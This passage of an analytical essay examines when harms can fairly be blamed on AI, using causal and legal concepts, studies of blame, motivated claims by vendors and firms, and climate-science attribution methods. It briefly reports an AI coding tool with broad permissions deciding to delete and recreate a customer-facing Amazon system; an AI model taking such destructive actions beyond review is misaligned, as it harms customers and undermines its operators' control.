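# Over-attributing harms to AI and the credibility of risk communication

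## What it means to blame a harm on AI

An attribution claim states that something caused, or helped to cause, a particular harm. Doctors make one when they attribute a patient's lung cancer to smoking, and climate scientists make them about heatwaves and floods. People now make them about artificial intelligence too, such as that a chatbot led to a suicide, that automation eliminated jobs at a firm, or that AI is responsible for a wave of cyberattacks. Some of these claims are well supported, but others have little evidence beyond the fact that an AI system was present where the harm occurred.

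Over-attribution means giving AI a larger causal role in a harm than the evidence available at the time supports, and under-attribution means giving it a smaller one. Someone who blames AI for a harm on a hunch has therefore over-attributed, even if they later turn out to be right. Both errors matter because misidentifying the cause of a harm leads to the wrong remedy. Exaggerated claims may also reduce the credibility of people who warn about the dangers of AI, meaning an audience's readiness to believe the next thing they say.

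### A missed appointment

In an invented case, a hospital uses an AI tool to rebook outpatients when a doctor cancels a clinic. The tool moves one patient's follow-up scan from the 20th to the 13th. A clerk covering two desks approves the change in a batch of sixty without opening any of them. The letter goes to an address the patient left two years ago. She arrives on the 20th, the next free scan is three months away, and by then a tumour has grown. The local paper reports that an AI error delayed a cancer diagnosis.

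The paper's sentence could mean any of three things. The weakest is *involvement*, which means that an AI system was in use somewhere in the events. The hospital's logs quickly show whether it was. But the tool would have been involved even if it had worked perfectly, and we can't infer its effect from its involvement.

*Contribution* is a stronger claim, that the tool made the harm more likely or worse, alongside other causes. Checking it requires a comparison, which climate scientists have turned into a formula. Here, the comparison is whether patients miss more appointments when the tool moves them than when a clerk does. If they do, perhaps because the tool brings scans forward at short notice and the clerks never did, then the tool contributed, even if other things also went wrong.

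Another claim is that the tool was a *but-for cause*, a factor without which the harm would not have happened. The term comes from the courts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in English-speaking legal systems. The result depends on what would have happened without the tool. The tool was a but-for cause if the clerk would have left the patient on the 20th, but not if she would have picked the 13th herself and posted the letter to the same old address. The legal scholar Stapleton argues in *Choosing what we mean by "causation" in the law* that the most useful causal inquiry for lawyers compares the actual world with a specified hypothetical one. People who make but-for claims about AI seldom describe this hypothetical world, called the counterfactual, which is the situation as it would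 have been without the factor under study.

Something can be a but-for cause of a harm by coincidence, so but-for causation does not always imply both of the other claims. Suppose the letter had reached the patient, and a car had hit her outside the hospital on the 13th. Without the tool, she would have been at home, but the tool did nothing to make road accidents more likely. Courts do not hold people liable for harms that their acts did not make more likely, even when the harm depended on the act.

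### Harder cases

The tool's suggestion and the clerk's approval were both but-for causes of the change, since it would not have happened if either had been missing. The clerk's role does not reduce the tool's, because but-for causes are not shares of a fixed total. Legal doctrine also supports counting the tool as a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later human act breaks the causal chain only when the person acts voluntarily and with great culpability, usually on purpose or sometimes recklessly. A rushed click is negligence at most, which is not enough to break the chain.

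Real approvals can be just as cursory. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of incident records for a Washington research centre, describes voice-recognition software that flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test for British visa applicants as suspicious. The testing company could declare a result invalid only if two staff members agreed, and they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The government then cancelled visas. The software contributed to those cancellations even though people reviewed the cases at every step.

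People do not ordinarily use the but-for test to judge who caused a harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants a story in which a user asks an AI system to make money and it hacks bank accounts, then had them rate each party's causal role from 0 to 100. When the AI system chose the method itself, its average rating was about 80 and the user's was 42. When the user ordered the hacking, the user's average was 82 and the AI system's was 62. In that second version, participants saw no significant difference in how much the harm depended on each party but still rated the user as more of a cause, seemingly because the user made the choice. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, participants judged the human more causal. These results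 therefore do not show a general tendency to blame AI.

When people take blame off an AI system, they have to assign it to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI, and 36% of them gave some to the AI system itself. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, part of that blame moved to the victim or the user instead of the company that deployed the system. Nguyen and colleagues connect this to Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator, such as our clerk, absorbs more responsibility than is fair.

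The but-for test gives the wrong answer when either of two causes would have been enough alone. Suppose the tool deletes the patient's booking by mistake, and that same morning a clerk independently deletes it from the backup list. If only one of these errors had happened, she would still have lost the scan, so by the test neither error caused the loss, which is absurd. Courts drop the test and hold both people liable when each did something harmful that would have been enough alone, but they mostly hold neither liable when each *failed* to do something. Someone attributing the harm doesn't have to follow the courts and can say that either error was enough, which is more informative than "AI caused it" and more accurate than "it would have happened anyway".

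It is harder to say whether an AI caused a harm when it failed to act. Suppose the patient had mentioned the 20th to the hospital's chatbot while asking about parking, and the chatbot had not checked the date. Did it cause the missed scan? The philosopher Sara Bernstein's *The Metaphysics of Omissions* illustrates the difficulty with a plant that died because nobody watered it. The plant would have lived if the gardener had watered it, but it would also have lived if the Queen of England had, and nobody wants to say that the Queen killed it. One proposed solution, which Bernstein credits to Sarah McGrath, is that norms determine which omissions count as causes. The gardener's omission counts because the gardener had promised to water the plant, and the Queen had not. On that view, whether the chatbot caused the missed scan depends on what the hospital built it to do and what it told patients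 to expect. If the hospital advertised the chatbot as a way to confirm appointments, its failure to check the date counts as a cause, as the gardener's failure to water the plant does.

A second check is to imagine that the chatbot did not exist. If the patient would have been no better off, the chatbot merely failed to help. If she would have phoned the front desk and a receptionist would have caught the mistake, the chatbot made things worse by displacing a safeguard.

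After a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had considered alerting police about the shooter's account months earlier but did not. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes lawsuits alleging that the company's investigators recommended calling the police and that its public-affairs team overruled them. If the allegation is right, people at the company are responsible for the failure to call. The claim that ChatGPT caused the shooting is separate and needs different evidence.

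The last complication is that the old address sat in the hospital's database for two years before anyone installed the tool. A clerk working by hand would have copied it too, which suggests the fault lies with the database. But if clerks used to ring patients after rebooking them, and the hospital dropped the calls when the tool arrived, then introducing the tool turned a harmless bad record into a missed scan, even though the software worked as designed. Hoffmann calls this *integration harm*, meaning damage that follows from putting a working system into a setting that does not suit it. Because such harm can occur without a malfunction, showing that the software worked correctly is a weak defence.

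In all of these cases, a party could have behaved badly without causing the harm. Suppose the clerk broke the rule by not checking the patient's record, but the date and address in it would have looked normal. The harm would have happened even if she had checked. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents, treats this as a separate finding, holding the negligent party responsible for the breach but not for the outcome. Likewise, a hospital can buy a shoddy, untested tool that plays no part in a given injury, and the tool's poor quality is not evidence that it caused the injury.

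### Who makes these claims

People who campaign about the dangers of AI have a motive to over-attribute harms to it, since a real victim makes an abstract risk concrete and may win the attention of donors and legislators. Many others also gain from blaming AI for a harm, and some gain from leaving AI out of the explanation.

Security vendors sell protection, so they can profit when a threat looks frightening. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), an April 2025 working paper by researchers at MIT's business school and staff of the vendor Safe Security, stated that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The figure is the share of attacks, 2,272 out of 2,811, carried out by criminal groups that the researchers classed as users of AI. They put the group LockBit in that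 class, for example, and so counted all 815 of its attacks. This method does not show that AI was used in each attack, let alone that it drove them. The evidence for the classification was also poor. Gooding (2025) pointed out that none of the US government advisories cited in the paper mention AI.

Blaming AI gives journalists a better story, and a claim tends to become more definite as they repeat it. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on a security trade site, that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence". There is probably a selection effect too. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, depends on press coverage, and Hoffmann notes that it therefore over-represents incidents that grab attention.

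Both sides in a lawsuit have money at stake. Liability generally requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, so the plaintiff's lawyer has to argue that this was the case and the defence has to argue that it wasn't. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, accuse OpenAI of designing a defective product. According to TechSpot, the company replied that ChatGPT did not cause his death and that his own misuse of it had "caused or contributed to" the harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company also pointed to risk factors that he had described as going back years before he used the chatbot. Those risk factors bear on whether he would have died without it, but an existing vulnerability does not by itself rule out that the chatbot contributed. The law has long held that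 a victim's unusual vulnerability does not excuse the defendant. Lawyers also need clients, and Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), a law firm's account of the Canadian shooting, includes an invitation to victims' relatives to get in touch.

AI companies usually don't want their products blamed. After an outage in its cloud business, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically badly configured access controls, and added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. According to the Financial Times account summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let an AI coding tool make changes on its own, with broad permissions and no mandatory second review. These accounts are more compatible than they sound, because loose permissions and an AI agent's action can both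 be but-for causes, just like the clerk and the scheduling tool. Gizmodo observed that a person could have made the same error, but in this case none did. Whether the AI tool was a but-for cause depends on what *would* have happened without it. Amazon's claim that something similar *could* have happened with another tool doesn't settle this, because the same is true of nearly every accident.

Some organisations find it more comfortable to blame AI. The consultancy Oxford Economics suspects that some firms cite AI to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when the real reason is something like past over-hiring (Fortune, 2026). Rogelberg (2026) reports that Sam Altman has agreed that some companies do this, though as head of OpenAI he has his own reasons to play down AI's part in job losses. If the firms were hoping to please investors, they often failed. The Irish Times (2026) cites an analysis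 in which fewer than half of job-cut announcements lifted the share price the next day, and companies that mentioned AI then trailed the Nasdaq index by almost 10% over thirty trading days.

Politicians also use this excuse. The Star's *Fake news* (2025) describes President Trump dismissing a video of an object falling from a White House window as probably AI, after his press team had indicated that it was real. He then said that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI." The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney call the benefit to people in his position the "liar's dividend," because a guilty person can deny what is true once anything might be fake.

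None of these examples of over-attribution came from an AI safety organisation. They are clear cases rather than a representative sample, so they cannot show who over-attributes most. They do show that an exaggerated claim about AI is weak evidence that the claim came from an advocate.

### Warnings are a different kind of statement

A warning is about the future. If a hospital manager says in January that the new tool might cause missed scans, and none are missed that year, she was not necessarily wrong. The risk may have been one in five, as she thought, or the staff may have listened to her and prevented missed scans by phoning patients. The fair way to judge a warning is by whether the evidence at the time justified it, given the consequences of being wrong in each direction. One year without a missed scan is weak evidence about whether she was right, but a long run of warnings can be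 scored against what happened.

An attribution claim about a past event gets no such latitude. By the time the newspaper went to print, the tool either had or had not helped to delay this patient's scan. The reporter may not have known which, and may have had good grounds for a guess, but later events can only reveal the answer, not change it.

Claims about past harms and forecasts of future ones get mixed up in practice, sometimes conveniently. After security researchers criticized the ransomware paper and MIT's business school took it off its website, Michael Siegel, one of its authors, said its main points were that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it and that companies can prepare. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) presents this as a retreat from a definite percentage to a warning. The warning is reasonable, and Siegel and his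 coauthors could have published it without any figure for 2024. But the headline claim was about attacks that had already taken place, and a sensible forecast is not evidence for it. Advocates face the same temptation whenever they offer a past incident as proof of a coming danger, even though anyone can check the incident now, while the forecast may need more time.

### The argument in four premises

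The argument that over-attribution damages the people who warn about AI is plausible and easy to take for granted, but it fails if any of its four separate premises is false.

1. *People over-attribute harms to AI, often enough to matter.* The doubt is that the net error may run the other way, since press-based records probably under-count quieter harms such as those of integration.
2. *The errors come to light.* Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that only 5.8% of new entries in the AI Incident Database had drawn an official response from a developer or deployer, so many mistaken accounts may simply stand.
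3. *Exposure lowers the credibility of those who warn about AI.* An audience that catches a vendor or a newspaper exaggerating may hold it against that vendor or newspaper and nobody else.
4. *That loss outweighs the urgency gained.* The gain may be real and immediate, as in a classroom study cited by Richards and colleagues in which working with the incident database increased students' sense of urgency about AI harms, while the loss could turn out to be small or short-lived.

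## How climate science attributes extreme weather

Finding out whether people over-attribute harms to AI requires first estimating how much AI contributed to those harms. Climate scientists make this kind of estimate for heatwaves, floods and droughts. They compare the probability of an event in the actual climate with its probability in a climate that people had not warmed. They have learned from two decades of these comparisons where the method works and how much the answer depends on the exact question.

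### From a flood to a formula

Until 2003 most climate scientists avoided discussing how human activity had affected any particular storm or heatwave. As Wehner (2023) recalls in *Connecting extreme weather events to climate change*, they would say that nobody could tie a single event to climate change, but that the event was consistent with expectations. The UK government's *To What Degree can the October/November 2000 Flood Events be Attributed* more carefully described attribution as impossible "by looking only at that event", which leaves open what a comparison with other events might show.

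In January 2003 the River Thames rose to within 30 centimetres of the kitchen door of Myles Allen, a climate scientist at Oxford. According to E&E News' *Disasters are getting worse. How much are we to blame?*, a meteorologist on the radio said that scientists could not tell whether climate change had caused the flood, only that similar floods might become more frequent. Allen thought they could do better, and said so in his *Nature* commentary *Liability for climate change* (2003). The New Statesman explained his proposal this way: if past emissions have made a flood ten times as likely, they account for 90% of the damage, and emitters should pay in proportion to their emissions.

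The 90% comes from a formula that climate scientists adapted from epidemiology. Let p1 be the probability of the event in today's climate, and p0 its probability in the counterfactual climate, without human emissions. Then:

risk ratio = p1 / p0

fraction of attributable risk = 1 − p0 / p1

A risk ratio of 10 gives a fraction of 0.9, a ratio of 2 gives 0.5, and a ratio of 1, meaning no change, gives zero.

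In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) applied the formula to a real disaster. They set a threshold for average summer temperature across a large part of Europe at 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 mean, which only the summer of 2003 had exceeded since records began in 1851. They used a climate model to estimate how often summers would exceed it with and without human influence on the climate, and concluded with more than 90% confidence that human influence had at least doubled the risk. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives their central estimate as a risk ratio of 4 (range 2 to 10), which corresponds to a fraction of 0.75 (range 0.5 to 0.9).

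In a passage quoted in Inkstain's *European Heat Wave* (2004), they called it "an ill-posed question" whether warming had caused the heatwave in a simple deterministic sense, because almost any such heatwave might have happened by chance in an unmodified climate.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, took the same position. Its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) stated that individual extreme events cannot be attributed to outside influences, though a change in their probability might be. The panel also noted that Stott and colleagues had assumed European summers were getting warmer but not more variable. There was some evidence that summer temperatures had also become slightly more variable, which could itself have made extremes more likely.

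Pall, Aina and colleagues (2011) then returned to the floods of autumn 2000 in *Anthropogenic Greenhouse Gas Contribution to Flood Risk in England and Wales*, feeding simulated rainfall into a model of river flow. In nine out of ten cases, their results indicated that emissions had raised the risk of flooding by more than 20%, and in two out of three by more than 90%. The estimate is imprecise, but no estimate had existed ten years earlier.

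### What the fraction means

Suppose a heatwave has a probability of 0.04 in any one summer with warming, and 0.01 without it. The risk ratio is 4 and the fraction of attributable risk is 0.75. A newspaper would be wrong to report that warming caused 75% of the heatwave.

In 10,000 summers with warming, we would expect about 400 such heatwaves, and in 10,000 without it about 100. Warming accounts for 300 of the 400, which gives the 0.75. That fraction describes a large collection of heatwaves, and we can't divide any one of them into a part that warming caused and a part that it didn't. The lecture outline *Operational attribution* recommends treating weather events as indivisible, like deaths. If smoking explains three-quarters of the lung cancer deaths in a town, it does not follow that smoking caused three-quarters of each death.

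The fraction of attributable risk also doesn't measure how much of the heat came from warming. One degree of warming can quadruple the number of summers that pass a high temperature threshold, even though a stalled weather system still causes most of the excess temperature in each of those summers.

Allen's liability proposal assigns a percentage of the damage to emissions, but it works as a way of splitting the cost over many events. If 400 heatwaves each cost about the same and emitters paid 75% of the cost of each, they would pay the equivalent of the full cost of 300. That is the right total, even though nobody could identify which 300 they were paying for.

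### Necessary and sufficient causes

We can use the number 0.75 to draw conclusions about a single heatwave only under certain assumptions. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015) set these out in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, which applies the causal theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl to climate. Given that the cause and the event both occurred, the *probability of necessary causation* is the probability that the cause was a but-for cause, meaning that the event would not have happened without it. Given that neither occurred, the *probability of sufficient causation* is the probability that adding the cause would have produced the event.

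The probabilities of necessary and sufficient causation can differ greatly. Hannart and colleagues imagine someone who fires a gun in a public place that looks deserted and injures a person standing a kilometre away. The probability of necessary causation is close to one, since the victim would have been unharmed without the shot, but the probability of sufficient causation is close to zero, because almost any such shot would hit nobody. A court would probably convict, because it considers whether the shot was necessary for the injury.

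Under two assumptions, both probabilities follow from p1 and p0:

probability of necessary causation = 1 − p0 / p1

probability of sufficient causation = 1 − (1 − p1) / (1 − p0)

Necessity has the same formula as the fraction of attributable risk. With probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01, necessity is 0.75 and sufficiency is 1 − 0.96/0.99, or about 0.03. Without warming, 9,900 of the 10,000 summers have no heatwave, and warming would turn 300 of those, or about 3%, into heatwave summers. So warming was probably a but-for cause of this heatwave, although it would rarely produce a heatwave in an otherwise ordinary summer.

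One assumption is *exogeneity*, which means roughly that nothing else influences both the cause and the event. It holds in climate simulations because the researchers set the greenhouse gas levels themselves. The other is *monotonicity*, which means that the cause never prevents the event. For example, it rules out warming preventing a heatwave that would have happened in the cooler world. Hannart and colleagues consider such cases physically unrealistic for a broad class of weather events. If exogeneity holds but monotonicity does not, the formulas give only minimum values.

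They also reanalysed the 2003 heatwave, using round figures from within the published ranges. If such a summer comes once in 1,250 years without human influence and once in 125 years with it, necessity is 0.9 and sufficiency only 0.007. If the question is instead why Europe had *at least one* such summer in 200 years, the probabilities are about 15% without human influence and 80% with it, so necessity and sufficiency are both roughly 0.8. They acknowledge that this second calculation treats the climate as constant for two centuries, and that a more realistic one would lower sufficiency in particular.

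Hannart and colleagues use the distinction to answer an objection from the climate scientist Kevin Trenberth, who argued that nobody can ever assert that emissions caused a weather event because every such event has many causes. They reply that this amounts to requiring a cause to be both necessary and sufficient, which is far too strict, since it would mean that the gunman did not cause the injury.

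They also connect the formula to civil law, where the plaintiff has to show that the harm more likely than not depended on the defendant's act. The probability of necessary causation must therefore exceed one half, which under the two assumptions means a risk ratio above 2. Stott and colleagues reported almost exactly that level for 2003. At the time, Allen wrote a companion article with a senior British lawyer about when the fraction would become high enough to matter to a court, according to Grist's *Study says human activity raises risk of heat waves; lawsuits possible*.

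### From a disaster to a published statement

World Weather Attribution is a scientific initiative that studies disasters while they are still in the news. When it started in 2015, its members concentrated on the attribution calculation. The group's *Pathways and Pitfalls in extreme event attribution* recounts how they learned that this was only one of eight steps. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2020) describe all eight in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses*. One of their examples is the rain that flooded southern Louisiana in August 2016.

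Researchers first choose an event. They are supposed to choose it for the harm it did, such as the number of people killed or affected, or because a weather service or aid organisation asked for a study, and never for the answer they expect. They also check that observations go back far enough and that climate models can represent that kind of weather.

Next they define the event in numbers. For the Louisiana flood, they used the highest three-day rainfall at weather stations along the central Gulf Coast, and asked how warming had changed the probability of at least that much rain. The definition affects the result. Averaging temperatures over a large area removes local noise and so raises the risk ratio, while picking the place and days with the most extreme weather makes the event look rarer. The protocol therefore requires them to write down their definition and justify it.

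Researchers then look for a trend in the observations. They almost never have the 150 years of consistent records that would be ideal. Because extremes are rare, they fit a statistical curve to the extremes of the whole record, allow it to shift as the globe warms, and read off the probability of the event now and in about 1900. They leave out the event that prompted the study. Nobody would have done the study without it, so including it would exaggerate the trend. In Louisiana, they found that rain this heavy now comes about once in 500 years and is 2.8 times as likely as it was in 1900, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 3.8.

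A trend alone does not show what caused it. To separate warming from other influences, researchers need climate models, and many models reproduce extreme weather badly. Researchers discard any model that is too coarse to represent the event, fails to match the observed statistics of extremes, or seems to produce extremes for the wrong reasons. For example, they checked whether about a third of the simulated downpours on the Gulf Coast occurred without a hurricane. If fewer than two models pass, researchers do not consider the attribution robust.

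In India, the models simulated strong warming of the year's hottest afternoon, but observations showed no trend because irrigation and air pollution had offset the warming. The models left out irrigation and probably underestimated the effect of pollution. A researcher who relied on them without checking them against observations would have blamed warming for a change that had not happened.

The researchers use the models that pass to estimate the event's probability in the current climate (p1) and in a climate without warming (p0). One way is to run a model many times under current conditions and many times with pre-industrial levels of greenhouse gases, then count how often the event occurs in each set. For the rain that Storm Desmond brought to northern England and Scotland in December 2015, a one-in-five-year event in the current climate was roughly a one-in-ten-year event in the simulations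 without warming.

The researchers then combine the results from observations and models into one risk ratio, which they prefer to call a "probability ratio" because it covers only the weather, not the damage. They widen the ratio's uncertainty range if the models disagree by more than chance would explain, and they give no ratio if the models and the observations show incompatible trends.

Attribution studies consider the people exposed to the weather in a separate step. Excess deaths from heat in Paris and Barcelona more than halved after the cities adopted heat plans following the 2003 heatwave. An estimate based on temperature alone, assuming people were as vulnerable as before, would have been wrong. Philip and colleagues therefore quantify the weather and usually describe changes in vulnerability in words.

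Finally, they write the public statement, using templates for four outcomes: warming made the event more likely, made it less likely, made no difference, or had an effect that nobody can yet assess. They aim to put equal effort into publicising all four. They also advise against giving only a lower bound, because most popular accounts dropped the words "at least".

### Two answers about the same heatwave

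In July 2010 the daily average temperature in Moscow reached 87°F (about 31°C), compared with a normal 65–67°F. The University of Colorado Boulder (2011) cites an insurer's estimate that the heat and wildfire smoke killed at least 56,000 people in western Russia. Carbon Brief's *New Russian heatwave study solves climate conundrum* compares two seemingly opposite explanations that separate groups of scientists published in 2011. Randall Dole and colleagues concluded that the heatwave was mainly due to natural variability. Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou estimated an 80% probability that the July record would not have occurred without warming, and wrote that this contradicted the conclusion of Dole's group.

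Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012) argued in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* that the two approaches could both be right, because one measures the heatwave's magnitude and the other its probability. They compared about 1,600 simulations of the 1960s with about 1,200 of the 2000s. A heatwave as severe as that of 2010 occurred once in 99 years in the first set and once in 33 years in the second, which gives a risk ratio of 3 and a fraction of attributable risk of 0.67. Most of the probability therefore came from the warming between those decades. But a once-in-33-years heatwave was only about 1°C hotter in the 2000s than in the 1960s, and July 2010 was more than 5°C above normal, so most of the heat was natural. A small rise in temperature across all summers can have a large effect on the probability because few summers get that hot, and the rise brings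 many more of them over the threshold.

Rahmstorf and Coumou had studied yet another quantity, the chance of setting a new record by any margin, which had risen about fivefold. Their result did not depend on the size of the heatwave, which was central to the work of Dole's group.

The studies also disagreed about whether the region's July temperatures showed a trend. Dole's group had found no significant trend over 130 years. Otto and colleagues found one by using data from 1950 onwards and comparing them with global temperature instead of fitting a straight line over time. They called their figures illustrative because their model ran about 3°C too hot and they had to correct for it. I think the different questions explain most of the apparent contradiction, but a real dispute about the data remains.

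*Role of Soil Moisture vs. Recent Climate Change* (Hauser, Orth and Seneviratne, 2016) studied another cause of the heatwave, the dry soil that preceded it. According to ClimateChangePost, the paper found that dry soil alone made a severe heatwave six times as likely, climate change since 1960 roughly tripled the risk, and the two together raised it thirteenfold. The separate fractions are 0.83 for the soil and 0.67 for the warming. Because they add up to 1.5, they cannot be shares of one heatwave, just as the missed scan could not be divided into shares for the hospital's tool and its clerk.

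### Missed effects and false ones

According to the World Meteorological Organization's *(Un)Natural Disasters* (2016), many people had heard, wrongly, that scientists can never link an individual event to climate change, while others blamed climate change for events without clear evidence. A researcher who guards against one of these mistakes usually becomes more prone to the other.

Suppose warming has doubled the frequency of some kind of storm, from two a century to four, and we have one century of records from before the warming and one from after. If storms arrive independently and researchers blame warming whenever the warmer century had more of them, they will detect the doubling about 73% of the time. But they would also blame warming about 40% of the time for storms whose frequency had not changed. A conventional statistical test keeps those false positives below 5%, but with so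 few storms it would miss the real doubling about nine times in ten. Researchers would then usually find no significant effect, and it would be wrong to conclude from this that warming had no effect.

In 2015 Trenberth, John Fasullo and Theodore Shepherd argued that the standard method works poorly for events like these. Whether a storm forms and where it goes depend on atmospheric circulation, and the effect of warming on circulation is uncertain and hard to distinguish from natural variability. They proposed taking the weather pattern as given and asking how a warmer sea and moister air had changed its impact. Scientists now call this the *storyline approach*. A researcher can use it to conclude that warming made a storm's rainfall heavier, even when nobody knows whether such storms have become more common.

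Critics worried that the storyline approach would overstate human influence, but Elisabeth Lloyd and Naomi Oreskes defended it in 2018. According to Philip and colleagues, Lloyd and Oreskes held that neither method is absolutely right or wrong, and that the choice should depend on what people want to know. Philip and colleagues accept that storylines help to explain how an individual event came about, but prefer probabilities for routine work. A storyline does not show how often similar events will occur, and it takes expert judgement to interpret.

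They also point out that tightly constrained simulations can mislead. The weather pattern before a disaster was close to ideal for producing it, so almost any change to the simulation can make the disaster less likely. If researchers cool the simulated world and the storm weakens, they may conclude that warming had strengthened it, even though almost any change could have weakened it. Researchers can check for this by running a warmer simulation as well. If the storm also weakens in that one, the first result was probably an artefact.

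Both approaches are defensible as long as readers do not confuse their conclusions. A finding that warming made a storm wetter does not mean that the storm would not have happened without warming. Warming may also have affected the rain even if researchers cannot detect a change in how often such storms occur. Whether it is worse to miss a real effect or to report a false one depends on the decision. For an engineer choosing the size of a storm drain, missing a real increase is the greater risk, while a court ordering a company to pay damages needs more protection against a false positive.

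Prior knowledge can ease the trade-off. If earlier research has established that warming makes a type of event more likely, Philip and colleagues sometimes test only for an increase, which makes a real increase easier to detect. Large sets of simulations also help by providing more data.

### When the answer is no

Attribution studies do not always find that warming contributed to an event. When São Paulo ran short of water, researchers found no trend in rainfall over the area that supplies the city. The city's population and water use per person had grown until demand exceeded what the system could supply. Warming made a 2013 cold wave in Peru much less likely, with a risk ratio of 0.08.

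The risk ratio for the 2015 Ethiopian drought could have been anywhere from 0.3 to 5. Philip and colleagues list the drought as an example of warming making no difference. That seems too strong, since the range includes a fivefold increase, and "we cannot tell" would be a better description. They give that answer for the 2017 Mediterranean heatwave. Observations showed that such heat had become at least five times as likely since 1950, but the available models exaggerated the variability of extreme temperatures over the area, so the researchers made no formal attribution. Keeping to their rule about models probably meant not blaming warming for something it had contributed to.

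These cases show that the method does not always find that warming contributed to an event. They don't show how often warming contributes to disasters in general, because researchers do not study a random sample. Philip and colleagues acknowledge that in many published studies, researchers seem to have chosen events expecting a positive result. Even an impartial rule for choosing events would leave some bias, because events that warming has made rare are seldom available to study. Media demand adds to the bias by drawing attention to sudden disasters and to places that already interest the press.

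Critics also object to the speed of these studies. World Weather Attribution often publishes its results before any journal has reviewed them. The group responds that its method has passed peer review, according to Scientific American's *When Disaster Strikes, Is Climate Change to Blame?*. Philip and colleagues add that journals may not want another routine application of a known method, but they still call for review when a study uses new procedures, or when it concerns a place where people dispute climate change or falsely blame it.

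This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because reviewers of a method cannot check how a team later defines a particular flood or which models it discards, and those choices can change the result. The initiative also publishes a full scientific report with enough detail for others to repeat the analysis, which does more to meet the objection if someone repeats it.

### The state of the field in 2026

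In July 2026 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution*, their first assessment of the field since 2016. According to the report, confidence in attribution is highest for extreme heat and cold and for large-scale heavy rain. It is lowest for events such as thunderstorms and tornadoes, which depend on processes too small for most global models to represent, and for places with short or patchy records. VX News' *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather* adds that droughts, tropical cyclones and wildfires fall in between, and that the committee saw room for improvement even for the types of event it understood best.

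The committee partly agreed with critics of rapid studies. It recommended that programmes that routinely produce them undergo periodic peer review, that researchers apply several methods to the same event, and that the field agree on a common framework. Demand for quick answers is still growing. In late 2025 the European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service announced an attribution office that would publish two assessments a month, each within a week of the event.

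In 2003, suing oil companies for climate damage was "only a thought experiment", according to The New York Review of Books. Plaintiffs have since cited attribution studies in cases against companies and governments. The National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather and Climate Events and Their Impacts* (2026) describes such studies as potentially useful in legal contexts, but according to VX News the committee did not prescribe how courts should apply them. A risk ratio for a flood compares the world with and without all human emissions, so a case against one company also needs estimates of that company's share and of how much damage the extra water did. The National Academies consider attributing health and economic damage a promising but still emerging field.

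### What is missing for AI

Climate scientists can simulate a world without emissions and test the same model against a century or more of observations, but nobody has a tested model of a teenager's life without a chatbot or a labour market without language models. Sometimes a direct comparison can replace the model. The hospital could randomly assign each appointment change to the tool or to a clerk, then count how many patients in each group missed their scans. If 3% missed them in the tool's group and 1% in the clerks' group, the risk ratio would be 3. This works only where the same task is done both with and without AI and someone records the outcomes.

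Keeping count means recording exposure, which is the number of people, uses or decisions in which the harm could have occurred. A news report about one missed scan describes a single harm but doesn't give that total. Researchers need the total to estimate p1, the probability of the harm with AI, and a similar figure for clerks to estimate p0, the probability without it.

There is also no agreed way to define the event when a death follows conversations with a chatbot. Stott and colleagues used a threshold of 1.6°C, but here the event could be a suicide by anyone who used chatbots, by anyone who used them daily, or by anyone who discussed suicide with one. Each definition gives different probabilities, so someone who chooses the definition after seeing the case can pick one that gives the answer they want.

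Even with good data, the two assumptions behind the formulas may fail. Lonely or distressed people may turn to chatbots more than others do, and heavy users would then have a higher suicide rate even if chatbots had no effect. This would violate the exogeneity assumption and could lead researchers to over-attribute deaths to AI.

A failure of monotonicity can hide real harm. Suppose that 100 people in a large group would die by suicide if chatbots did not exist. Chatbots save 20 of them by persuading them to seek help, but lead to the suicides of 20 people who would otherwise have lived. The total is still 100, so the risk ratio is 1 and the fraction of attributable risk is zero. Yet a chatbot was a but-for cause of 20 of those deaths, and a company would be wrong to cite the unchanged total as evidence that its product did not cause one of them.

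## What AI incident databases record

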